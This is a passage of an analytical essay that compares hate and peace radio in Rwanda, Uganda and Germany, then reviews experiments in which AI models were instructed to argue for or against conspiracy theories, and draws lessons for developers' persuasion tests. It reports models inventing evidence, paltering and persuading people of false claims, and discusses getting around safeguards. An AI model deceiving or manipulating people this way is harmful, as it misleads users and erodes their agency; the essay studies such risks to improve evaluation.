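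The effect of a broadcast depends on what people would otherwise have heard or done. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015), in *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media*, give the example of violent films, which reduce crime in the short run because some viewers would otherwise have spent the evening doing something more dangerous, such as getting drunk. RTLM had little competition. On the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported the news. Rwanda had 30 to 60 independent newspapers at the time, but few people in the countryside could read them. Radio also faced weak competition when it weakened the LRA, because the main rival account of the amnesty came from commanders whom many fighters had reason to distrust. No one has tested a reconciliation drama against a hate station competing for the same listeners.

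The listeners' own wishes probably mattered most. Most people in the LRA wanted to go home before they heard any messages. Paluck suspects that Musekeweya also built on views its listeners already held. Rwandans had long honoured marriage between groups, and some were already tired of hearing proverbs about how the weak should sit quietly with their arms crossed. She suggests that campaigns work best when they strengthen ideas that are already gaining support.

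The best evidence comes from Germany, where one radio network's politics changed over time. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without access to radio. When the Weimar government introduced news slanted in its own favour, the Nazis' popularity grew more slowly where people could receive it. That changed during the campaign for the last competitive election, when Hitler was in office and the broadcasts favoured his party. Radio later helped the Nazis enrol members and incited ordinary citizens to commit anti-Semitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities.

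Those later effects varied by place. Nazi radio was most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been high. Where it had been low, the propaganda made people less inclined to do what it urged. A national average used in the formula above could therefore hide a large rise in some towns and a fall in others.

Coppock (2019), in the draft book *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues nearly the opposite, that persuasive information moves everyone's views in the same direction and by about the same amount. The two positions are partly compatible, because his claim is about views and the German results are about actions. If a broadcast shifted everyone's views equally, it would lead more people to act in a town where many were already close to acting. But an equal shift cannot explain why the propaganda reduced the number of offenders in tolerant places, where it should have produced a few more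 or no change.

If the German pattern is general, radio mostly strengthens whichever side is already strong locally. Peace broadcasts would then work best among people who are tired of fighting and worst where hatred is strongest, which is where donors most want them to work. The talk show in eastern Congo that made its listeners less tolerant fits this prediction, but it is only one programme.

### Reversibility

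The deaths radio contributes to are permanent, but a norm it encourages lasts only as long as people keep acting on it. A broadcaster's gains can disappear quickly, as they did in Germany. In an earlier discussion paper on the same research, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that radio under the democratic government had reduced the Nazi vote share between 1930 and 1933, and that the Nazis wiped out the whole effect within one month of taking control of the stations.

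Attitudes shaped by radio can fade, whether the broadcasts promoted hatred or reconciliation. Two decades after the genocide, villages that had received RTLM in 1994 showed no difference in ethnic attitudes from those that had not, so the hate broadcasts' effect on attitudes may have worn off, but the harm to their victims was permanent.

The two protective campaigns also differ in how long their effects are likely to last. A person who has left the LRA and reached home has usually left for good, so the results of defection messages can accumulate, and they survive if the station closes. The norms encouraged by Musekeweya could fade. It is unclear how long they lasted, though Paluck noticed that participants talked about the programme with neighbours outside the experiment, which could help a norm to take hold in the wider village. Because a hate station needs to succeed only once, a drama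 of this kind has to work in every year in which someone might incite a massacre.

### Peace campaigns can be randomized and hate campaigns cannot

The two kinds of broadcast are hard to compare partly because researchers have to study them differently. They can choose at random which villages hear a reconciliation drama, as Paluck did. No ethics board would allow the same experiment with calls to murder, so evidence on hate radio has to come from stations that others built and from terrain that happened to block the signal in some places.

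Economists examined RTLM because a genocide had followed its broadcasts. A hate station that listeners ignored would attract few researchers, so the known cases are likely to overstate the average effect of hate radio. Research on peace radio is also selective, because sponsors choose which programmes to evaluate and successes are easier to publish. There is no reason to expect these two biases to be the same size and cancel out.

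The designs also produce different measurements. Randomized trials need safe access to villages for months, so researchers mostly run them where people are not killing each other, and they measure answers to questions and small acts of cooperation. Researchers studying hate radio count defendants after a catastrophe. DellaVigna and La Ferrara explain that the kind of variation available determines which effects anyone can estimate. Economists can use film releases to measure how violent films affect crime over a weekend, but DellaVigna and La Ferrara know of no credible estimate of the effects of years of violent media. For radio and mass violence, researchers have a good short-run estimate for incitement and only rough long-run estimates for reconciliation.

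The fairest comparison would change only the message and keep the method and audience the same. Experimenters can do this with AI systems by instructing them to argue for either side, though not about anything as grave as killing. Among the radio studies, only the German one comes close to this comparison.

### How far the symmetry goes

The German case is the best evidence that radio's harmful and protective effects are similar in strength. The same people heard the same network under two governments, and it first reduced support for the Nazis and then increased it. Adena's *How Did Radio Broadcasting Affect Public Support for the Nazis* describes the later effects on party membership and anti-Semitic violence as "similarly strong" to the earlier effect on votes. The Rwandan figures are consistent with this, since the rough persuasion rates for RTLM and Musekeweya overlap. The LRA study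 adds that broadcasts can reduce killing itself, not only approval of it. Anyone who accepts that RTLM recruited killers has little reason to reject the defection results, because both findings rely on chance differences in radio reception caused by hills.

But votes and assaults are different outcomes, so "similarly strong" cannot mean exactly equal. The Nazis also controlled the police by the time the propaganda turned violent. The German evidence supports the claim that radio can have effects in both directions, but it does not show how much of the lethal effect came from the state.

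Even if hate and peace stations have equal persuasion rates, incitement has the larger effect when most people are peaceful, because it has more people left to convert. In the rough calculation for RTLM, 13 of every 100 Rwandans who might have joined in the killing would have done so without any encouragement. A hate station with a persuasion rate of 15% would recruit 13 of the other 87, doubling the number of attackers. A peace station with the same rate would dissuade only two of the original 13. If it came on air after the hate station had recruited its 13, it would have to dissuade half of the 26 attackers to return to the original number.

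In the LRA the proportions were reversed. Nearly all the intended listeners were already inside the armed group and most of them wanted to leave, so even a modest persuasion rate could bring out a useful number. The LRA result is therefore a poor guide to what radio could have done in Rwanda in early 1994. Peace broadcasters there would have had few committed killers to win over, and their main task would have been to keep the other 87 from joining once RTLM began urging them to. Neither Paluck nor Armand and colleagues tested whether a broadcast can do that.

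## Experiments in which AI systems persuade in opposite directions

Researchers have randomly assigned people to talk with AI models told to argue either for or against the same kind of claim. They have used conspiracy theories because such false beliefs are harmful enough to matter and researchers can correct them before participants leave. In the main experiments, each participant exchanged typed messages with a chatbot alone and usually reported a personal belief, so the results provide little evidence about perceived norms or behaviour in groups.

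### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The first well-known experiments tested only whether AI could weaken conspiracy beliefs, not whether it could strengthen them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then gave the description to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, and instructed it to change the person's mind. A control group talked to the same model about an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The conversations lasted about eight minutes.

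Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, belief had not risen again when the researchers asked ten days later and again two months later. But only 27% of the people who talked to the model about their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards it. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, that the longings that draw people to such theories remain.

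The researchers asked participants what they intended to do but did not observe their behaviour. Participants said they would be more likely to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but their intentions to join a protest supporting it were low to begin with and did not reliably change. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true. The researchers left open whether a model would be as persuasive when arguing for something false.

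These figures come from the original article, which the journal *Science* has since flagged. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently. The researchers say a reanalysis supports their findings, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 they added corrected files to their data archive, *Data from* (2024). The number of people in the main analyses dropped from 2,190 to 2,044, and the archive still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months.

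### The same model arguing for and against

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model told to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false.

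The table shows how many points out of 100 belief moved in the direction the model argued for. In every row except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
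| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

These experiments directly test whether the effects in the two directions are equal in size. In the first experiment they differed by about 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0), so the truth had at most a very small advantage when the model was free to lie. The experiments had no control group, but belief in the 2024 control groups had fallen by only 1% to 3%, too little to change the comparison.

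Costello and colleagues found one difference in favour of the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Starting ratings may partly explain this. Only people who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, and only those who started at 40 or above could fall by 40. The average starting rating was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise. Relative to the available room, the average effect was slightly larger for the false side. The model moved people about 30% of the distance to full belief, compared with 22% of the distance to full disbelief.

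Participants who trusted AI more tended to shift further, and frequent users of AI tended to shift less, whichever side the model took. Political views made no reliable difference. This suggests that the model persuades people in a similar way in both directions.

Testing only undecided people makes the comparison fair but limits what the experiments show. Most people reached by a campaign for or against a fringe theory already reject it or have never believed it. The experiments do not show whether a model could persuade a firm sceptic to believe a theory as easily as it persuades a believer to give one up.

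### Holding the model to accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues stopped allowing the model to invent evidence and told it that it must use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims for conspiracy theories that were rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model became less than half as effective at raising belief in the theories but remained about as effective at lowering it.

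The instruction reduced the standard model's effect by 7.3 points, to an average of 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not do so. It often started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.6, the other 85% must have raised belief by about 7.8 points. So roughly 4 points of the reduction came from weaker arguments and 3 from the conversations in which the model did not promote the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to those conversations, but by their own averages, weaker arguments account for at least as much of it.

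That leaves an effect of nearly 8 points from a model that was trying to be accurate while arguing for a theory that was usually false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements. For example, a model arguing that the Moon landings were faked could correctly report that NASA erased its original tapes of the first landing but omit that copies of the broadcast survive. A fact-checker who judged each claim separately would find no errors.

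When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would argue either side, the case against the theory was still about 3 points stronger, but the interval almost reaches zero and the analysis was exploratory. The researchers also recruited participants for the third experiment separately, instead of randomly assigning people to the second or third, and the third group was about eleven years younger on average. This probably matters little, because age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed and the case against the theories worked equally well in both samples.

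Among the newer models, the developers' training made more difference than any instruction in the experiment. When told to argue for the theory, GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points on average among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models complied at least 88% of the time. Of those three, Gemini made the most false claims (89%) and raised belief the least, while Claude made the fewest (41%) and raised it the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that lying more makes a model more persuasive.

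The persuasive effects in the two directions were therefore similar in size when the instructions permitted lying and the model complied, but not when either the instructions or the model's training favoured accuracy.

### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. AI arguments against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. AI arguments for the theory had much smaller effects. The share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was only borderline reliable, and did not reliably change with Gemini.

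Costello and colleagues suggest that people are wary of spreading something that might be false because it could damage their reputation. If so, expectations about other people's reactions protected public conversation even where private beliefs had shifted, much as Rwandan listeners could change their behaviour without changing their beliefs. However, the researchers did not ask participants what they thought others would approve of, and nobody published anything. The first posts may also have mattered, because if most of them already leaned towards a theory that the writer found half credible, later posts had more room to move away from it.

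### Corrections and fading

People who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI might have lied to them, and a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The false belief was easy to reverse, but the conditions were very favourable. The correction came within minutes, with a confession, from researchers whom participants had some reason to trust.

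The correction, which ethics required, also prevented the researchers from measuring how long a belief planted by an AI lasts. They followed up on the protective effect after two months, but measured the harmful effect only immediately after the conversation.

The effects on political opinions fade considerably. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Changes in belief in a conspiracy theory may last longer because the belief depends on whether something happened, whereas people hear new arguments about policy every week. The studies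 used different follow-up periods and different kinds of question, so this explanation is untested.

### Many claims, true or not

The two Hackenburg studies help explain why a false case can be as persuasive as a true one. In the 2025 study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique built on listening and exchanging experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the information the model had about the person added less than half a point.

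The models persuaded by making many checkable claims, and each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Musekeweya, by contrast, seems to have relied on characters whose conduct listeners could copy. *Just the facts* (2025), an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the debunking dialogue, found that the effect on conspiracy beliefs persisted under most changes to how the conversation ran.

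The models were less accurate when they made more claims. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also had a second model choose the replies it expected to be most persuasive. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since one model did not become more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information. That test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

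In the 2026 study, an AI, ordinary survey workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers all tried to persuade British participants on the same policy questions. The AI beat every human group by 4.6 to 8.2 points. Coaching the debaters with the same AI did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers made the AI write at a debater's speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

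Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment in which a demand for accuracy weakened the case for conspiracy theories. If only the number of claims mattered, the demand should have made little difference, since each conversation still contained about 12 substantive claims. The subject matter may explain the conflict. Most policy questions have plenty of accurate facts on both sides, so a model can stay truthful and still have enough material. A false theory has fewer and less striking accurate facts to support it. If so, a demand for accuracy would restrain persuasion towards plainly false claims much more than persuasion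 towards a harmful policy or hostility to a group, which a speaker can often defend with selected facts.

Neither Hackenburg study compared a harmful direction with a harmless one. In the 2026 study, the debaters chose the positions they thought they could argue best, and every persuader argued for those positions. The study's last experiment measured behaviour, which is rare in this research. After a conversation with an AI or a canvasser, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The experiment had no arm in which the persuader argued against giving.

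### Hostility between groups and support for violence

Some of the debunking researchers have applied the method to beliefs that feed hostility. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, used fact-based conversations with a chatbot. According to ADL, the American organisation against antisemitism that supported the study, the conversations durably lowered belief in the theories and made participants more favourable towards Jews. This is closer to the Rwandan case than most AI research, because RTLM's claim that Tutsi were about to take over also alleged a hidden plot by an ethnic minority. But the favourable feelings are self-reported attitudes, not behaviour.

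In another experiment, researchers recruited 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants talked to a chatbot about their theory, read a fact sheet with 15 sourced items, or chatted about cats and dogs. New Atlas reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that the chatbot could counter the theories while they were still spreading. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), the researchers' account, shows that their first set of instructions ended with a line of mock computer code that turned coercion off and listed accuracy and empathy among the model's values. They dropped the line from the second experiment because its terms had no defined meaning, and they never tested whether it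 had affected what the model did.

Other teams have tried to reduce dislike between supporters of rival political parties. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested whether contact with an AI could do this, including in one experiment on behaviour and one that followed people over time. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) describes a two-session experiment in which 527 Americans practised political argument with an AI. The researchers varied which side people argued, the format of the dialogue and whether they were paid, and found that the effect on attitudes depended on the design of the conversation. They warn against treating AI dialogue as a cure for polarization.

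The most relevant result on violence comes from *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which tested AI conversations in which people met disagreement from their own side or agreement from the other. The researchers asked participants how far violence by their own party against the other was justified, on a scale from "never" to "always". Neither kind of conversation meaningfully changed the answers or support for undemocratic tactics, even though the paper's title refers to reduced polarization.

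Approval of violence was already low in this sample, so it could rise much more than it could fall. But an experiment that tried to raise it would have to make some participants approve of political violence.

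## What the radio studies imply for tests of AI persuasion capability

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, mainly the ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks. They disagree about whether persuasion is one of these abilities, and those that include it are still working out how to measure it. The radio studies show which tests would have detected the effects of radio and which would have missed them, though they cannot show how persuasive an AI model is.

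### What developers and regulators assess in late 2026

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which made persuasion one of four risks to track and grade from low to critical. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and names five more capabilities for further research, none of them persuasion. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and through investigations of misuse.

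OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with tools from about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. RTLM would meet most of these criteria, and even a fraction of the deaths that Yanagizawa-Drott attributed to it would count as severe. But RTLM incited violence without AI, so an AI system would meet the novelty criterion only if it let someone do so on a scale, or at a cost, that was previously out of reach.

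One critic told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's decision was a mistake, given the growing persuasive power of language models. A safety researcher outside the company thought it reasonable to rely on the terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer risk than help with a chemical or biological attack.

OpenAI returned to persuasion in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three but not of this one, for which it has set no risk tiers. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. The older framework, which remains the foundation of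 OpenAI's safety practice, still omits persuasion. That could change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version. In late October, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, which means helping users make their own decisions. It conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

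OpenAI probably added manipulation because of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's chairs, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describe its safety chapter as one way for makers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act.

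Google has gone furthest towards setting a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025), its AI laboratory, introduced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current wording in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of people's interactions with it, and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google labels the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, on the grounds that manipulation does harm more slowly than other misuse and that society can defend itself. The American decision not to jam RTLM is a reason to doubt society's ability to do so.

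Anthropic, the developer of Claude, does not appear to have a persuasion threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary of version 3.0 of its safety policy, lists chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, automated AI research, autonomy and cyberattacks, but not persuasion. The summary is weak evidence of the current position because Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

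### Measuring norms and behaviour

A year of Musekeweya shifted listeners' group behaviour and their answers about conduct but did not make them believe the drama's claims. Most researchers test a chatbot's persuasiveness by asking people how true they think its claims are. A developer who tested the drama this way would have concluded that it had no effect. A test of persuasion should therefore ask about perceived norms as well as beliefs, and record what people do.

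Norms are hard to measure, and several of Paluck's questions about them asked about participants' own conduct. In a test about hostility to refugees, researchers could ask separately for a personal belief ("Should our town admit refugees?"), a descriptive norm ("Of 100 adults here, how many would sign a petition against them?") and a prescriptive norm ("How many would disapprove of a neighbour who signed?"). If participants give a number out of 100 instead of agreeing or disagreeing, researchers can also survey the town and check whether the conversation made people's estimates more or less accurate. A model could make people behave worse simply by convincing them that their neighbours are more hostile than they really are.

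Behaviour is best measured when participants do not think of it as part of the test, as with the stereo. A chatbot study could end by letting participants choose a partner for a paid task or give away part of their payment. Google DeepMind (2026) did something similar, measuring attitudes before and after a conversation and then eliciting behaviour. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers behaviour, but it leaves out norms.

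Another gap is that the threshold refers to people's interactions with the model, but users it persuades may influence people who never talk to it. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right about spillover, a test limited to people who had heard RTLM would have missed most of the station's effect on the militias. To find out whether a chatbot's effect also spreads, researchers could recruit pairs of friends or housemates, let only one of each pair talk to the model, and question both a week later.

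Private conversation may also change beliefs without changing norms, the reverse of the Rwandan result. Musekeweya's listeners saw one another's reactions, but someone typing to a chatbot doesn't learn what their neighbors have heard. A developer who expects a model to join group chats or post in public forums would have to test it in those settings.

### Comparing like with like

Paluck's control communities heard a health drama. In an AI test, the equivalent is a conversation with the same model, of the same length and friendliness, on a topic that should not affect the outcome. Without this control, the estimate includes the effect of being listened to for ten minutes. The control topic needs its own pilot, because a control conversation that changes the outcome would distort the comparison.

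Comparing a persuasive conversation with a neutral one with the same model isolates the effect of the content, but it cannot show whether AI adds to the danger, because a leaflet making the same case might work as well. Google defines the additional harm in its threshold relative to a world without generative AI, so a test of that threshold needs a non-AI arm. Google DeepMind's design has one, along with two arms in which participants talked to a model under explicit or non-explicit steering. But both AI arms differ from the non-AI arm in medium as well as message, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. A fuller test would randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation with a model, a neutral conversation with the same model, or a human-written text making the same persuasive case.

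AI researchers can vary the treatment more easily than radio researchers can. A chatbot test with one set of instructions, however many people take part, has the same weakness as the Congo experiment with its single talk show. Researchers can instead write 50 sets of instructions, assign them at random and measure how much the effect varies among them. This variation matters for safety because someone trying to cause harm would look for the instructions that work best rather than average ones.

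### When whole groups are the unit

If a model persuades people in groups, researchers have to randomize groups and correct for neighbours who answer alike. The divisor in that correction is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of people in each group. ICC, the intraclass correlation coefficient, is the share of variation that lies between groups, written as ρ in earlier sections. The effective sample is the number of participants divided by the design effect.

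For Paluck's 480 people in groups of 40, an ICC of 0.02 gives a design effect of 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78 and an effective sample of about 270, compared with the 163 calculated earlier for an ICC of 0.05. The last column of the table gives the smallest effect that a study with two equal arms would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, which is 5.6 divided by the square root of the effective sample.

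| Design with 480 people | ICC | Design effect | Effective sample | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, each alone | 0 | 1 | 480 | 0.26 |
| 12 groups of 40 | 0.02 | 1.78 | 270 | 0.34 |
| 12 groups of 40 | 0.05 | 2.95 | 163 | 0.44 |
| 48 groups of 10 | 0.02 | 1.18 | 407 | 0.28 |
| 48 groups of 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 331 | 0.31 |

The figures for 12 groups are slightly optimistic, because so few groups also make the variation between them hard to estimate. Researchers gain more by adding groups than by interviewing more people in the same places. With 12 groups and an ICC of 0.05, the effective sample can't exceed 12 / 0.05 = 240, however many people they interview.

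None of these designs could detect an effect the size of the pooled estimate for radio drama on trust, 0.10 standard deviations. Detecting one that small would take an effective sample of about 3,100, which means about 4,500 people in 450 groups of ten if the ICC were 0.05. A developer that tested a model on a dozen groups and found no effect could rule out only a very large one.

The number of groups also limits the strength of the evidence. In an exact test on matched pairs, like the one applied earlier to the Rwandan data, the smallest possible two-sided p value is 2 / 2ᵏ for *k* pairs. With five pairs, p cannot fall below 0.06 even if every pair favours the treatment, while with eight it can reach 0.008. Researchers should also not take the ICC from a survey done before the experiment, because people who discuss something together tend to give more similar answers, which raises the ICC.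 The conversations being tested may themselves cause this rise.

Ordinary chatbot experiments do not need the correction because they assign individuals who never meet. Each of their thousands of participants counts as a separate observation, but the experiments provide no information about how people influence one another.

### Testing protection to infer harm

Nobody can ethically test how well a model incites killing. Researchers could instead test how well it reduces hostility or false belief and assume that it could do the opposite about as well. This substitute is attractive because the participants may benefit and researchers can follow them for months. The assumption also seems to have some support, since GPT-4o, when free to lie, moved undecided people about equally in each direction.

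The inference is reasonable only under narrow conditions. The model must argue both sides equally readily and follow the same rules about truth for each. The audience must have as much room to move in one direction as in the other. The two outcomes must be opposites, such as more or less belief in one claim, and must be reached through the same kind of conversation.

The protective test failed as a guide to harmful persuasion for the newest models tested, even in this favourable setting. Among the three that mostly complied, Gemini 3 Pro was the best at talking people out of conspiracy theories, followed by Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The order was reversed for talking people into them. Three models is a small sample, and some of the gaps may be due to chance. Still, anyone who had used the protective test to decide which model needed the tightest controls would have chosen Gemini 3 Pro,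 the least effective of the three at promoting conspiracy theories.

Researchers could try to correct for this with a ratio. They would divide the model's harmful effect by its protective effect on a topic where testing both directions is safe, then multiply its protective effect on a dangerous topic by the result. Costello and colleagues' figures give a ratio of 1.12 for GPT-4o with its safeguards removed (13.6 / 12.1), 0.42 for the standard model told to be accurate (4.6 / 11.0), 0.64 for Gemini and 1.36 for Claude. So if a model lowered agreement with a hostile claim by 10 points, the estimated harmful effect would be anywhere from 4 to 14 points, depending on the ratio used. The method also works only if a ratio measured on one topic holds for another, which nobody has tested.

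If a model does poorly on a test of protective persuasion, that is especially weak evidence that it lacks harmful persuasive ability, because a model that cannot reduce approval of violence among people who already reject it might still be able to increase it. A strong result should be taken more seriously as a warning, although it can be a false alarm if the model relied on facts that a harmful argument would lack.

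Another problem is that the mechanisms differ, for example between escaping in secret and joining a crowd. A model that was good at helping one frightened person leave an armed group might be no use for coordinating an attack, and the reverse could also be true. Even a perfect test of the first ability would be weak evidence about the second.

Ordinary research ethics allow some tests of persuasion in the harmful direction. Researchers can persuade consenting adults of a false but harmless claim and correct it the same day, as in the conspiracy experiments. They can invent a rivalry between two teams created for the study and see whether a model makes members less willing to share money with the other side. They can also let players pay to destroy someone else's winnings, as in the game used in Mozambique. Such tests use small acts of spite as a substitute for violence, and it is unknown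 how well these acts predict violence.

Ethical limits on persuasion tests are stricter for groups than for individuals. Researchers can correct a person who agreed to be misled, but if the effect spreads, it reaches neighbours who never agreed to take part and whom the researchers may not be able to find. Review boards should therefore be least willing to approve tests of harmful persuasion that use the designs closest to the radio studies. Tests of protective messages carry risk too, as the talk show in eastern Congo showed, so any group test of an AI meant to promote peace needs measurements along the way and a rule for stopping.

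### Capability and reach

A persuasion test estimates how a conversation with a model affects the people who take part. The harm a model does also depends on whether it will argue for the harmful side, whether safeguards stop it, and whom it reaches.

| Factor | In the radio campaigns | In an AI system | How to study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a message changed in those who heard it | What the model changes when it tries | Randomized experiment with safeguards off |
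| Willingness | What presenters chose to broadcast | How often the model agrees to persuade, or does so unasked | Repeated requests, and ordinary use without any request |
| Safeguards | Jamming, or a commander's ban on radios | Refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans | Attempts to get around them |
| Reach | Transmitters, airtime and trusted speakers | Number of users, time spent and access to an audience | Usage records and studies of real campaigns |

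Google DeepMind measures capability, which it calls efficacy, separately from willingness, which it calls propensity. The distinction matters for a model such as GPT-5.2, which usually refused to argue for conspiracy theories. Those refusals protect people using the product, but they do not show how persuasive the model would be if someone removed them.

The persuasion rate makes the role of reach easier to see. The number of people a campaign moves is roughly

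people moved = *N* × *e* × (1 − *y*₀) × *f* × *c*

where *N* is the population, *e* the share who receive the message, *y*₀ the share who need no persuading, *f* the persuasion rate and *c* the share of attempts that get past the model's refusals and the developer's safeguards. Take an invented case with 10 million people, half already convinced, a persuasion rate of 15% and no safeguards. If 1% of the population talks to the model, it moves 7,500 people. If 20% do, it moves 150,000, and safeguards that block four attempts in five cut that to 30,000. A laboratory test would report the same 15% each time.

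Radio broadcasters had to attract listeners. The defection campaign needed many stations, long daily airtime and speakers whom fighters trusted, and RTLM had a popular format and the support of the men in power. A test that pays people to sit through a persuasive conversation does not have to win their attention, so it is closer to Paluck's organised listening sessions than to an ordinary broadcast.

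This supports OpenAI's view that some of the risk shows up only after release. A developer can see how many accounts are running the same political script and read what its model wrote to them, whereas nobody could see who in the LRA was listening. But monitoring works only on systems the developer runs, so it cannot cover a model whose weights anyone can download. It may also miss a campaign in which a few people use a chatbot to write scripts and then read them out on the radio. And it detects harm only after it has begun.

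Google considers reach in its decisions and treats a small private release as less risky than a public one. That is sensible as long as the release stays small. If the model later spreads to millions of users, today's capability measurement will still be informative, but a risk estimate based on its current audience will not. Developers should therefore publish the capability result separately from the risk estimate, even when limited reach makes the present danger low.

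### Two ways to read a protective success

If a model durably reduced hostility between two groups in a well-run trial, the result could be read as a sign that persuasion has become strong enough to worry about or that societies have a new defence. The LRA campaign can support either reading, since its messages led some people to risk their lives by escaping and probably also prevented many deaths.

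How worrying a persuasion test's result is depends on what the listeners already wanted. If AI mainly strengthens existing wishes, as the defection messages did, a trial with tolerant volunteers will underestimate how much harm it could do among people who already hate. A model that could turn committed enemies into friends would be more alarming, because it would not seem to need a receptive audience.

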